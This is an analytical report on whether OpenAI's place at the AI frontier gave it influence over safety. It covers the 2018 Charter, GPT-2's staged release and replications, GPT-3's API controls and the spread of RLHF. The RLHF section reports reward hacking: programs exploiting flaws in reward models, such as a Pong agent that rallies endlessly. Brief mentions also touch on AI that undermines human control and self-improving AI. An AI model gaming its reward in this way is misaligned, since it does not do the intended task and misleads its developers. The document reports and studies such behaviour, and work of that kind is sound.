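# What OpenAI's place at the AI frontier has bought it in influence over AI safety

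## The Charter's claim and how to test it

OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a non-profit artificial intelligence research laboratory. In 2018 it published its Charter, a short statement of the principles it meant to follow in pursuing its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

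In most of the Charter, OpenAI promises to do things, such as spread the benefits of AGI widely, do the research that would make it safe and cooperate with other institutions. In the paragraph on "technical leadership", OpenAI instead makes an empirical claim. It argues that it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be "effective" in dealing with AGI's effects on society, and that arguing for good policy and safety would not be enough on its own.

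Whether this is true matters a lot. OpenAI also wrote in the Charter that it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and a company that builds the most capable systems it can is taking part in that race. The extra competition may be justified if being at the frontier gives OpenAI real influence over how others handle the risks, but if it gives little, OpenAI may simply have made the race faster.

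### Models, compute and the frontier

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Its developer starts with a huge set of numbers, the weights, and adjusts them in tiny steps until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next word of a text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls AI "grown more than designed", according to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*: it comes from repeating a simple optimisation step many times on a vast amount of compute, or computing power (chips and the time and electricity it takes to run them). Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence at the time, takes so much compute that few organisations can pay for it.

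Anyone who has a model's weights can run and alter the model, so a developer that publishes them cannot take them back. A developer can instead keep the weights on its own servers and offer access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other people's software send the model requests and receive its answers. The developer can then watch for misuse, cut off customers, and decide which outside researchers can study the model closely.

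Alignment is the problem of getting an AI to, in Pachocki's words, "try to do the right thing" by human standards. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* lists failures that include an AI whose actions on a user's behalf have unintended bad consequences and an AI that undermines human control. Safety covers both alignment and misuse, in which an AI does what a person wants but the person wants something harmful.

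A frontier developer is a company whose best models are among the most capable, so several companies can be at the frontier at once. A developer's capability lead is the time a rival would need to match its best model, which may be a year, a few weeks or no time at all. Being "on the cutting edge", as the Charter puts it, requires only a place at the frontier, not a lead. OpenAI added that it would "strive to lead" in areas close to its mission and expertise, which is a narrower ambition than having the best model overall.

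### Two claims in one sentence

In its sentence on technical leadership, the Charter claims that OpenAI could not do much about how AGI turns out without a place at the frontier. It also claims that arguing for good policy and safe practice would not be enough on its own.

If the necessity claim is true, so is the advocacy claim, but the reverse doesn't hold. A university group with no large model of its own might invent a test for dangerous capabilities that every big developer adopts. That would count against the necessity claim, because the group would clearly have had influence from outside the frontier. But it wouldn't show that advocacy is enough, because the group did technical work. A government institute with the legal power to inspect models would also count against the necessity claim.

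Neither claim implies that a place at the frontier is enough for influence, so both could be true even if OpenAI had the best model in the world and influenced no one. A list of things OpenAI changed while at the frontier, however long, cannot by itself show that being there was necessary. That also requires evidence of what organisations without frontier models managed to do, and of what would probably have happened if OpenAI had been one of them.

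The word "effective" is also ambiguous. One good counterexample would refute a strict reading of the necessity claim, while hardly anyone would deny a loose reading, on which a frontier model merely helps. The version worth testing is that OpenAI got others to substantially change how they handle AI risk, and could not have done so with smaller models or none.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe and beneficial AGI. It also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, typically once that project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. So OpenAI could foresee a situation in which the best thing it could do for safety was to give up its place at the frontier.

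### Five routes from capability to influence

The Charter does not explain how a capable model leads to influence. Five routes seem plausible, and OpenAI has since appealed to several of them.

Competitors study a strong developer's safeguards along with everything else it publishes, and may adopt them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its Preparedness Framework, the written rules in which it ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, "helped inspire" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that 16 AI developers signed at a global summit. The claim is modest but hard to check, because other developers had similar rules (Anthropic, a rival, calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy) and the signatories could have taken the idea from them. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that OpenAI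 now writes a "safety case" before any large training run that it expects to raise a model's capabilities much. A safety case is an explicit argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead, and Altman said he hoped other labs would build on the practice.

Officials may consult the company because it knows things about the technology that they cannot easily learn elsewhere. OpenAI also follows a strategy of iterative deployment, releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* credits this strategy with drawing people into the debate about AI more effectively than if they had never used the tools. But that argument depends more on wide use than on capability, so a popular chatbot some way behind the frontier might have done as well.

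A frontier developer also has access to models that nobody else can study. Some failures may appear only in the most capable systems, and some safety methods may only work with them. OpenAI reports that it used its o1 model's reasoning abilities to improve that model's alignment, an experiment that nobody could run on a model unable to reason well. One of the goals in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, is to build an automated AI researcher and work with it on alignment. In *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that an automated alignment researcher and an AI that improves its own successors look like very similar technologies, and he doubts that OpenAI is trying to avoid the latter. A developer can also share its access. If outside researchers can examine a model in depth before release, they get much of the benefit without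 having trained it.

Recruitment is the route with the most obvious counterfactual problem. People who want to study the strongest systems have a reason to work where those systems are, and a company that hires them can put more talent into safety work. This is a net gain only if they achieve more there than they would have at a university, an institute or a competitor. Their departure can also reverse the gain.

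Last, a lead lets a developer slow down for a while without rivals overtaking it. A two-week pause uses up little of a six-month lead but most of a three-week one. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. By itself, such a pause changes only OpenAI's own conduct. It becomes influence if others respond to it, perhaps because they read it as a costly signal, an act that makes a promise credible because someone who did not mean it would lose a lot by doing it.

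Two of these routes, slack and exclusive access to the most capable model, require an actual lead. Imitation, consultation and recruitment may need only a recognised place at the frontier, or just a good reputation. We can therefore infer little from evidence that officials listened to OpenAI about whether the company had enough of a lead to slow down.

Pachocki has offered another reason for staying at the frontier, unrelated to influence. In a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), he wrote that the strongest argument he sees for training much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI, though he added that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument depends on whether the defences work, but if he is right, frontier work might be justifiable even if the Charter's claim is false.

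### What counts as safety influence

Safety influence here means a change, traceable to OpenAI, in what other developers, governments or researchers do about AI risk. Anyone who credits the company with such influence in a particular case needs to answer four questions.

1. What changed? A meeting or a signature is weak evidence. A test that people now run, a rule in force or a release that a company held back is much better.
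2. Was the lead needed? This is the question about the counterfactual, and nobody can observe the answer directly. It helps to look at whether the idea was already around, whether those who adopted it pointed to OpenAI, and whether another frontier developer would soon have done the same. A place at the frontier may have been necessary where a lead was not.
3. Did it last? Companies can drop a voluntary practice as soon as it becomes inconvenient. A law is harder to drop, though legislators can weaken it.
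4. What did it cost? Some costs fall on OpenAI, in money, staff and trust. Others fall on everybody, above all if a release that taught people about risk also pushed rivals to move faster. That second sort is probably the hardest thing to measure in the whole subject.

A powerful company also has influence that has little to do with safety. The public policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June covers AI infrastructure and energy as well as the safety of frontier models. If OpenAI's standing gets a data centre connected to the grid sooner, this report does not count that as influence over safety.

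Many cases will be mixed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that the principles Altman published in 2026 also serve as a rationale for OpenAI's business decisions: if the aim is to put AI in everyone's hands, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. That overlap doesn't show bad faith. Motives usually can't be known, so it is more useful to ask whether a measure lowers risk and whether it binds OpenAI as well as its competitors. OpenAI accepted a standard of this kind in the Charter, where it pledged to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for the benefit of all.

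### How OpenAI has restated the claim

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI shifted the argument from public standing to research. It wrote that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models" and called the separation of safety from capabilities a false dichotomy. This describes the access route from OpenAI's own experience, but it is weak evidence. A company that mostly works with its own best models will naturally find that its best work came from them, and there is no comparison with what the same people might have done on weaker ones. OpenAI also wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress had to increase.

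In the 2023 essay, OpenAI still accepted limits on its ambition. It cited its promise to assist other organisations instead of racing them, the cap on shareholders' returns, and the non-profit's control of the business. It also favoured independent audits before releasing new systems, and thought the most advanced developers might at some point have to agree to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. OpenAI could not secure such an agreement alone, however good its models were.

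A year later, after a senior safety researcher resigned in protest, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, listed what the company had done for AI safety. In a statement that Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces in full, they credited OpenAI with raising awareness of the risks and opportunities of AGI, calling for international governance "before such calls were popular" and helping to pioneer tests for catastrophic risks. The first two are advocacy, which the Charter had said was not enough on its own. People may plausibly have listened because OpenAI had shown what large models could do, but the statement contains no evidence of this.

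The largest change came in April 2026, when *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five commitments: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the Charter's sentence on technical leadership and its promise to stop competing with a safer project. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compared it with the Charter and also found no mention of stepping aside. Business Insider counted twelve uses of "AGI" in the old document and two in the new one, according to Digital Today's *OpenAI revamps operating principles for first time in 6 years*. OpenAI had already dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*.

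OpenAI has replaced the old promise with a weaker statement. In 2018 it said that it might stop competing. In 2026 Altman said only that he expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". The company's reason for spending so heavily has also changed. Altman attributes its huge purchases of compute to a belief in universal prosperity, and doesn't argue that they give OpenAI influence over safety. His statement that "No AI lab can ensure a good future alone" is closer to the view of the Charter's critics.

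None of this is a formal withdrawal. The Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and Altman's post doesn't mention it. But the policy agenda of the same month names the five new principles as OpenAI's guide, which suggests that the company now works from those principles rather than the Charter.

By the end of the year, OpenAI was asking for common rules. Its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman, who wrote it, want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. They also favor success for many companies over "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner" (quoted in People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve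 human control*).

OpenAI argues that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind, and it offers itself as an example. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. This bears on the slack route because the pause would have hurt a company with a comfortable lead much less.

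## GPT-2's staged release and who followed it

OpenAI made its first big attempt to change how other developers handle risk in February 2019, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text. By doing this repeatedly, it could write stories and news articles that stayed coherent for several paragraphs, which earlier models could rarely do. AI researchers at the time usually published a model's weights with the paper about it, so that others could check the result and build on it. OpenAI released only the paper, part of the code and a much smaller model, saying that people might use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk.

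The best independent account is Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*. It draws on 42 interviews with 37 people, including people at OpenAI and researchers who reacted to its decision. They are not a random sample, since most of the researchers he wrote to never replied, and those who did probably cared more about risk than their colleagues. Shevlane joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in 2022 after finishing his draft.

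OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. A model's size is its number of parameters, or roughly its number of weights.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model | Published alongside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 February | 124 million | 8% | The paper and part of the code |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of the model's output and a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | 50% | A six-month report and a template for sharing agreements |
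| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 100% | A final report |

In February it was unclear whether OpenAI would ever release the full model. The company did not call the arrangement a "staged release" until May.

Fear of misuse was one of several motives. A senior OpenAI employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, remembered people telling him not to release the model before the American midterm elections of 2018. He and his colleagues also wanted to set an example. They thought AI researchers had to start changing their publication habits while doing so still looked faintly ridiculous, or they would not be ready when it mattered. And they were in a hurry, because OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before Google, whose researchers had written a blog post in January 2019 that mentioned generating realistic, long articles as an exciting application.

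OpenAI needed to be slightly ahead for GPT-2's staged release to make sense, since there is no point in withholding something that anyone can already download. The idea did not require a lead, and a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, written mostly by academics at Oxford and Cambridge with some OpenAI staff, had already asked whether researchers should delay publishing certain work. But Shevlane knows of nobody who had reorganised the sharing of AI research around risk before GPT-2. A co-author of the report who worked at OpenAI told him that it is easy to just talk about publication norms. The Charter's argument about advocacy looks right in this small case.

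### What OpenAI learned by waiting

Between releases, OpenAI had outsiders study the larger models. Researchers at Cornell University studied how readily people believe machine-written disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how terrorists and extremists might use GPT-2. Researchers at the University of Oregon examined GPT-2's biases, and others at the University of Texas at Austin examined how easily software can detect its text.

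OpenAI's August report gave early results from the Cornell study. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked among the model's outputs, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure reflects GPT-2's writing after human selection.

Machine-written text looked hard to detect, because existing detectors were right somewhat over 90% of the time and OpenAI thought a usable one would probably need 99.9% or better. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 genuine ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be genuine.

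By August, OpenAI had seen people use GPT-2 to complete code and correct grammar but had found no attempts at malicious use, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). In November it still saw no sign on public platforms of the machine-written disinformation it had feared. The evidence doesn't show whether the delay helped or GPT-2 was never much of a threat.

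### Who held back

OpenAI couldn't stop other groups from releasing similar models. By August it had spoken with more than five that had replicated GPT-2, and any of them could have put a copy online. Several groups with similar models chose not to release them, at least for a while.

Hugging Face, then a start-up working on conversational AI, wrote in May 2019 that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair because the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2, and that they expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. The company took fake news seriously but thought people were overstating the risk, and it doubted that anyone could suppress the technology. It followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for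 colleagues who had thought hard about the problem.

The chip maker NVIDIA trained a model more than five times the size of GPT-2 and did not release the weights. Cameron said it withheld them to avoid bad press. But NVIDIA did publish the training code, which helps sell chips and made it much easier for anyone with enough of those chips to train a similar model.

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, followed OpenAI's example despite disagreeing with it. In under two months they built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and software to detect its output. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, thought the greatest danger was keeping such models from researchers who could find defences. He held back the largest version because releasing it at once might "rub people the wrong way", but he sent it to researchers who emailed him,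 after looking them up on Google. The team released it to everyone in September, before OpenAI published its own largest model.

The biggest laboratories also kept some models private. Google withheld a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot in January 2020, citing unsolved safety and bias problems. Microsoft withheld a 17-billion-parameter model, and Cameron attributed this to concern about text generation. Shevlane could not interview the people who made these decisions. The explanation for NVIDIA and Microsoft comes from an OpenAI employee, who had some incentive to believe that OpenAI had made a difference.

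These groups changed what they released, and Hugging Face and AI21 named OpenAI as the reason, so OpenAI did influence safety. But a developer that holds back out of courtesy or to avoid press attention has not come to believe that the model is dangerous, and will probably stop holding back once those motives fade.

### Who went ahead

On 22 August 2019, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, publicly released a full-size copy of GPT-2. Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported that nobody had done so. The students' model performed slightly worse than the largest GPT-2 and better than the second largest. In September a team at the software company Salesforce published a 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave users more control over what it wrote. The team argued that publication helps researchers reproduce results and build defences, and that self-restraint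 by scientists is not an adequate way to govern misuse. They had consulted staff at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit to which many AI companies belong, and the staff did not recommend for or against release.

Training a copy was cheap by the standards of a large company. Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000. The Brown students used about $500,000 worth of computing, but that covered ten attempts, the first of which turned out best. Gokaslan thought a patient person could do it for under $10,000.

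Google gave the Brown students their computing for free, and all the replication projects that Shevlane describes ran on Google's cloud service. Gokaslan's explanation was that Google wanted researchers to publish work that used its own chips, which competed with NVIDIA's. The Google team did ask the students to release their model quietly, to avoid headlines about handing out dangerous computing power. Google was therefore helping people get round OpenAI's restrictions while another part of the company was withholding a chatbot.

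OpenAI was also partly responsible for this. Zellers's group and the Brown students had both wanted to study GPT-2. OpenAI offered Zellers a demonstration of one of the smaller versions, without the weights. He decided that his group couldn't do the research that way, so they built their own model. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

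Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious actor could have downloaded something like the full GPT-2 after about 4 to 7 months. That delay is also a rough measure of how long OpenAI's position gave it any leverage. The range fits the dates, since Zellers was emailing out his largest model within four months and Salesforce released its model in the seventh.

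This is a delay compared with OpenAI publishing everything in February. But if OpenAI had never built GPT-2, similar models might not have appeared any sooner. The people who copied it worked from OpenAI's paper and code, and one of them said the code was about 80% of what he needed. Cameron had good reason to expect something similar from Google soon, but nobody knows when it would have come or how Google would have released it.

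### Connor Leahy's reversal

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, was the person who found the code so useful. In June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He had spent around 200 hours on the project and used about $43,000 worth of computing, again provided by Google. He told Shevlane that he had thought OpenAI was a big organisation hoarding information out of greed, and that its warnings had made copying the model more attractive because doing something scary was cooler.

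Jack Clark, OpenAI's head of policy, called Leahy the next day. Clark explained the possible misuses in more detail than OpenAI had in public, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy liked him and came away more worried about the harms, but still inclined to publish.

Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Berkeley organisation that does theoretical work on making superintelligent AI safe. The researcher told him that releasing this model would do little harm in itself but would set a bad precedent. Developers of much more dangerous systems would one day need time to make them safe, the researcher argued, and would be less likely to take it if the field punished anyone who waited. Leahy changed his mind at once. He did not want to be known as the first person to break the norm, and he did not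 release the model.

MIRI had no frontier model, but in this case its argument succeeded where OpenAI's had failed. Being the developer may even have put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly call its own model dangerous without also seeming to claim a breakthrough, and many researchers took the GPT-2 announcement for hype. MIRI had no model to promote, and Leahy already admired its work.

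On the other hand, MIRI's argument concerned a precedent OpenAI had set. If OpenAI hadn't withheld GPT-2, Leahy would have had no norm to break. OpenAI's place at the frontier seems to have mattered for setting the precedent, and much less for persuading people to respect it. This is only one person's decision, and it had little direct effect because his copy turned out far weaker than the original. The decision also didn't settle his views on openness. By 2021 he was a leading member of EleutherAI, a volunteer group trying to build an open version of GPT-2's successor, because he wanted researchers with little money to be able to study it.

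### Why GPT-3 was easier to control

OpenAI described GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in a paper in May 2020 and began selling access to it through an API in June. It had 175 billion parameters and took more than 100 times as much compute to train as GPT-2.

GPT-3 cost more to copy than GPT-2, which limited who could do it. GPT-2 would generally fit on a single chip, but GPT-3 had to be split across many machines, which takes a team of good engineers. EleutherAI again asked Google for free computing, but Google could not spare enough chips for long enough. A cloud company called CoreWeave then offered to buy the hardware and let the group use it, but a global chip shortage delayed the orders. By February 2022 EleutherAI had built a model with 20 billion parameters, about a ninth of GPT-3's size.

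While no equivalent model was available elsewhere, anyone who wanted to use GPT-3 had to accept OpenAI's terms. According to Shevlane, the company banned certain uses, such as political applications and posting to social media, required developers to get approval before launching a product, and used software to scan the model's output for signs of misuse. It could cut off anyone who broke the rules. In April 2021, OpenAI found through its monitoring that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children, and it told the game's makers to add a filter.

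OpenAI's monitoring had gaps. In 2020 a Berkeley student, using a friend's access, published self-help articles by GPT-3 as if a person had written them. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. He continued for about two weeks and stopped by choice, not because OpenAI intervened. The articles were harmless, and OpenAI could not tell from the text alone that he was using them to fool people.

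Still, this gave OpenAI much more control than it had over GPT-2. In 2019 it had to persuade every group that could raise a few tens of thousands of dollars, and a single refusal was enough to defeat the effort. In 2020 it had to worry only about the few organisations that could afford to train a similar model. It did not have to persuade its customers, because it could cut off their access. The API also addressed academics' main complaint by letting them run experiments on the model without the weights.

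GPT-3 is therefore better evidence for the Charter than GPT-2 was, though only up to a point. OpenAI could control its own customers, but to influence other developers it needed them to copy the arrangement, and some did. AI21 and Cohere, a Canadian company, both trained models like GPT-3, sold access through an API and adopted usage rules very similar to OpenAI's. Shevlane found that AI21's name in its own terms of use often linked to OpenAI's Charter, apparently by mistake. Such direct evidence of one company's influence on another is rare. But OpenAI had also shown that selling access could be a business, and a company that wants to sell access has a good reason to keep its weights private whatever it thinks about risk.

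OpenAI could restrict access to the model, but it could not keep others from learning that making models bigger works. Leahy told Shevlane that researchers had widely thought of scaling as silly, which helpfully slowed progress, until OpenAI "just torched all of that". He called OpenAI's move potentially one of the most dangerous things anyone had ever done. OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper for safety reasons, but Cameron said that a delay of some months "doesn't really count". He added that the company was under pressure the whole time because a rival might publish first.

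Cameron thought GPT-3 gave OpenAI a head start of a year at most, but it took about two years for a model of the same size to become available outside the company that trained it. Meta shared one, OPT-175B, with researchers in May 2022, and an international research collaboration published another, BLOOM, later that year. Both groups said that restricted access to large models was holding back research, so keeping a model closed had given others a reason to release one, as it had with GPT-2.

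### Open weights and the restricted releases of 2026

Any norm against publishing the weights of powerful language models did not last. Meta and several Chinese companies published theirs as a strategy. OpenAI joined them in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2. Anyone can now download models far more capable than the one OpenAI thought too risky to publish in 2019.

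Some companies now restrict access to their most capable models. In 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview. That September, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon also began with restricted access, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*.

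This somewhat resembles 2019, when OpenAI gave the full GPT-2 to a few research partners before releasing it to everyone. Clark told MIT Technology Review at the time that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research. Chip Huyen, an engineer at NVIDIA, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but said it might set a precedent. Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, may also have carried the idea to Anthropic, which they later co-founded.

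But the risk alone could explain what the companies did. OpenAI held back GPT-2 because of a harm it imagined but later did not find. It restricted Astra after deciding that the model had crossed the highest threshold for hacking ability in its own safety policy. A company in that position has an obvious reason to choose its first users carefully, whether or not anyone there remembers GPT-2. Limiting early access also has an older precedent in computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. OpenAI drew on that precedent in 2019, when it called the GPT-2 release an experiment in "responsible disclosure".

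The claim that GPT-3 influenced later restricted releases is easier to defend. A developer can give a feature to some customers and refuse it to others only if the model runs on servers the developer controls. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 that a developer could use an API both to sell a frontier language model and to police its use, though it did not invent the API. Like GPT-2's staged release, these restrictions work only until somebody publishes the weights of a model that can do the same things.

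## Alignment research that other developers took up

OpenAI lost control of GPT-2 once other people could build something similar, but it should want rivals to copy its safety methods as widely as possible. The OpenAI method that rivals have copied most is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. It is now a standard part of how developers turn a raw language model into a chatbot. People who know the work well disagree about whether it has made AI safer.

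### How RLHF works

A language model that has only learned to predict web text will continue whatever text it receives. If someone asks it to explain the tides to a child, it may produce a list of similar requests. Nobody can write a formula for a good explanation, but most people can tell which of two explanations is better. RLHF uses this ability in three steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person says which is better.
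2. Researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It reads an answer and gives it a score.
3. Researchers train the original model by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score.

For the second step, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a formula that works like the Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

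e^a / (e^a + e^b)

Suppose A explains the tides simply and B is the list of similar requests. An untrained reward model might score A at 0.2 and B at 0.6, which gives A a 40% chance of being chosen. The person chooses A. The reward model's error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice, is about 0.91, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this error. After many comparisons, the scores might be 1.5 for A and −0.5 for B, which gives A an 88% chance and lowers the error to 0.13.

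If the original model can give only these two answers, and gives A one time in five, reinforcement learning on the scores alone would push it to give A every time. That would be fine here, but a reward model only approximates what people like, and a model trained hard enough on its scores tends to find answers that score well for the wrong reasons. Researchers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible model multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^((a − b)/β). The odds start at 1 to 4 and the scores differ by 2, so with β at 1 the odds rise to about 1.85 to 1, and the model gives A 65% of the time. With β at 0.5, it gives A 93% of the time, but any mistake in the reward model would also have a larger effect.

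Such mistakes are common. In one of the 2017 experiments, the reward model learned only from comparisons made early in training. A program playing the tennis-like game Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The researchers fixed this by continuing to ask people for comparisons as the program's behaviour changed.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

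OpenAI developed this method with DeepMind, where three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked. Christiano and colleagues used it to train programs, none of them language models, to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without access to the score. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and took three to five seconds to choose the better one.

With 700 comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. The Atari results were mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the program beat a standard method that had access to the score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. In Qbert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, which had no existing score, by making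 900 comparisons in under an hour.

Other researchers had been training programs on human ratings for years, and "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" borrowed heavily from methods that two other groups published in 2012. Its contribution was to make this training cheap enough for modern systems, by having people give feedback on less than 1% of what the program did. One Atari run needed about $25 of computing and, at the American minimum wage, about $36 of labour, which any university laboratory could have afforded.

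The first follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), did not need a frontier model either. The team, mostly at DeepMind with two members from OpenAI, combined human comparisons with recordings of people playing. Their program beat simple imitation of those recordings in seven of nine games, though they too found it exploiting flaws in the reward model.

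RLHF was harder to apply to language. Paul Christiano, who led the early work and left OpenAI in 2021, tried it in mid-2017 with the small language models of the time, but the results were too poor to pursue. A larger team at OpenAI took it up in 2018 and over the next two years got it to work for tasks such as summarising text.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, collected examples of good answers to around 13,000 requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of another 33,000 requests, which gave 6 to 36 pairs of answers per request for training the reward model. The last step, reinforcement learning, used 31,000 requests and no further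 human labels.

The contractors preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included some worked examples. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%.

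RLHF did much less to prevent misuse. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but this advantage disappeared without that instruction. When told to be toxic, it was more toxic than GPT-3. It was also no less biased than GPT-3. The researchers had told contractors to put helpfulness first when producing the training data, and they described the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions as perhaps its greatest limitation.

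### Which steps needed a frontier model

The model that won InstructGPT's most famous comparison was smaller than the full GPT-2, which was already public. The reward model used to train it had 6 billion parameters, and EleutherAI had published a model more than three times that size a month before the paper appeared. A well-funded group without a frontier model could probably have done something similar, though it would have had to pay contractors to label data.

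OpenAI used GPT-3 to show that RLHF works on a very large model and takes little compute compared with the original training. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion calculations per second for a day), while the RLHF run for the largest InstructGPT model took 60, less than 2% as much. Ouyang and colleagues also found that mixing some ordinary text prediction into the training limited the loss of ability on other tasks, which they called the "alignment tax". Both results gave other developers a reason to adopt the method, and only a developer with a model that large could have obtained them.

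OpenAI also had customers, and many of the requests in InstructGPT's training data came from people using its API. These requests differed considerably from the public datasets that other researchers were using. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57% of what customers wanted, while question answering and classification, which are easy to grade automatically, made up only about 18%. When OpenAI trained GPT-3 on two of the public datasets instead, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. The test somewhat favored InstructGPT because it used requests from OpenAI's own customers. Still, OpenAI had learned what people do with a language model, which an outsider could not easily have found out because it required having a popular model, though not necessarily the best one.

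Within months of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Anthropic and DeepMind had both published work on chatbots that they had trained with RLHF. They hardly needed InstructGPT to persuade them, because they had learned of RLHF by working on it with OpenAI or at OpenAI. DeepMind had helped to invent the method, and two of the 2017 paper's authors, Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, had gone on to co-found Anthropic. Anthropic's 2022 paper came out only a month after OpenAI's, so the work was probably well under way already.

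Better evidence of OpenAI's influence comes from researchers with no connection to the company. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, credits Ouyang and colleagues with setting out the RLHF procedure and lists several simpler methods that other researchers have since built on it. In RLHF, a reward model's scores determine how far the language model's odds of giving each answer should move. Direct preference optimization, developed at Stanford University in 2023, uses the change in those odds in place of the scores, so it needs no separate reward model. Another method needs only a rating of good or bad for each answer, rather than comparisons between answers. Such methods make preference training practical for small groups working on open models. RLHF has lasted longer and spread further than GPT-2's staged release, mostly without OpenAI's help after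 2022.

### Whether RLHF helped

Critics accept that RLHF spread but doubt that this did much for safety. They argue that it mainly made language models pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money and sped up the AI race. Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends the work against this charge, and the comments on it contain the most useful version of the dispute.

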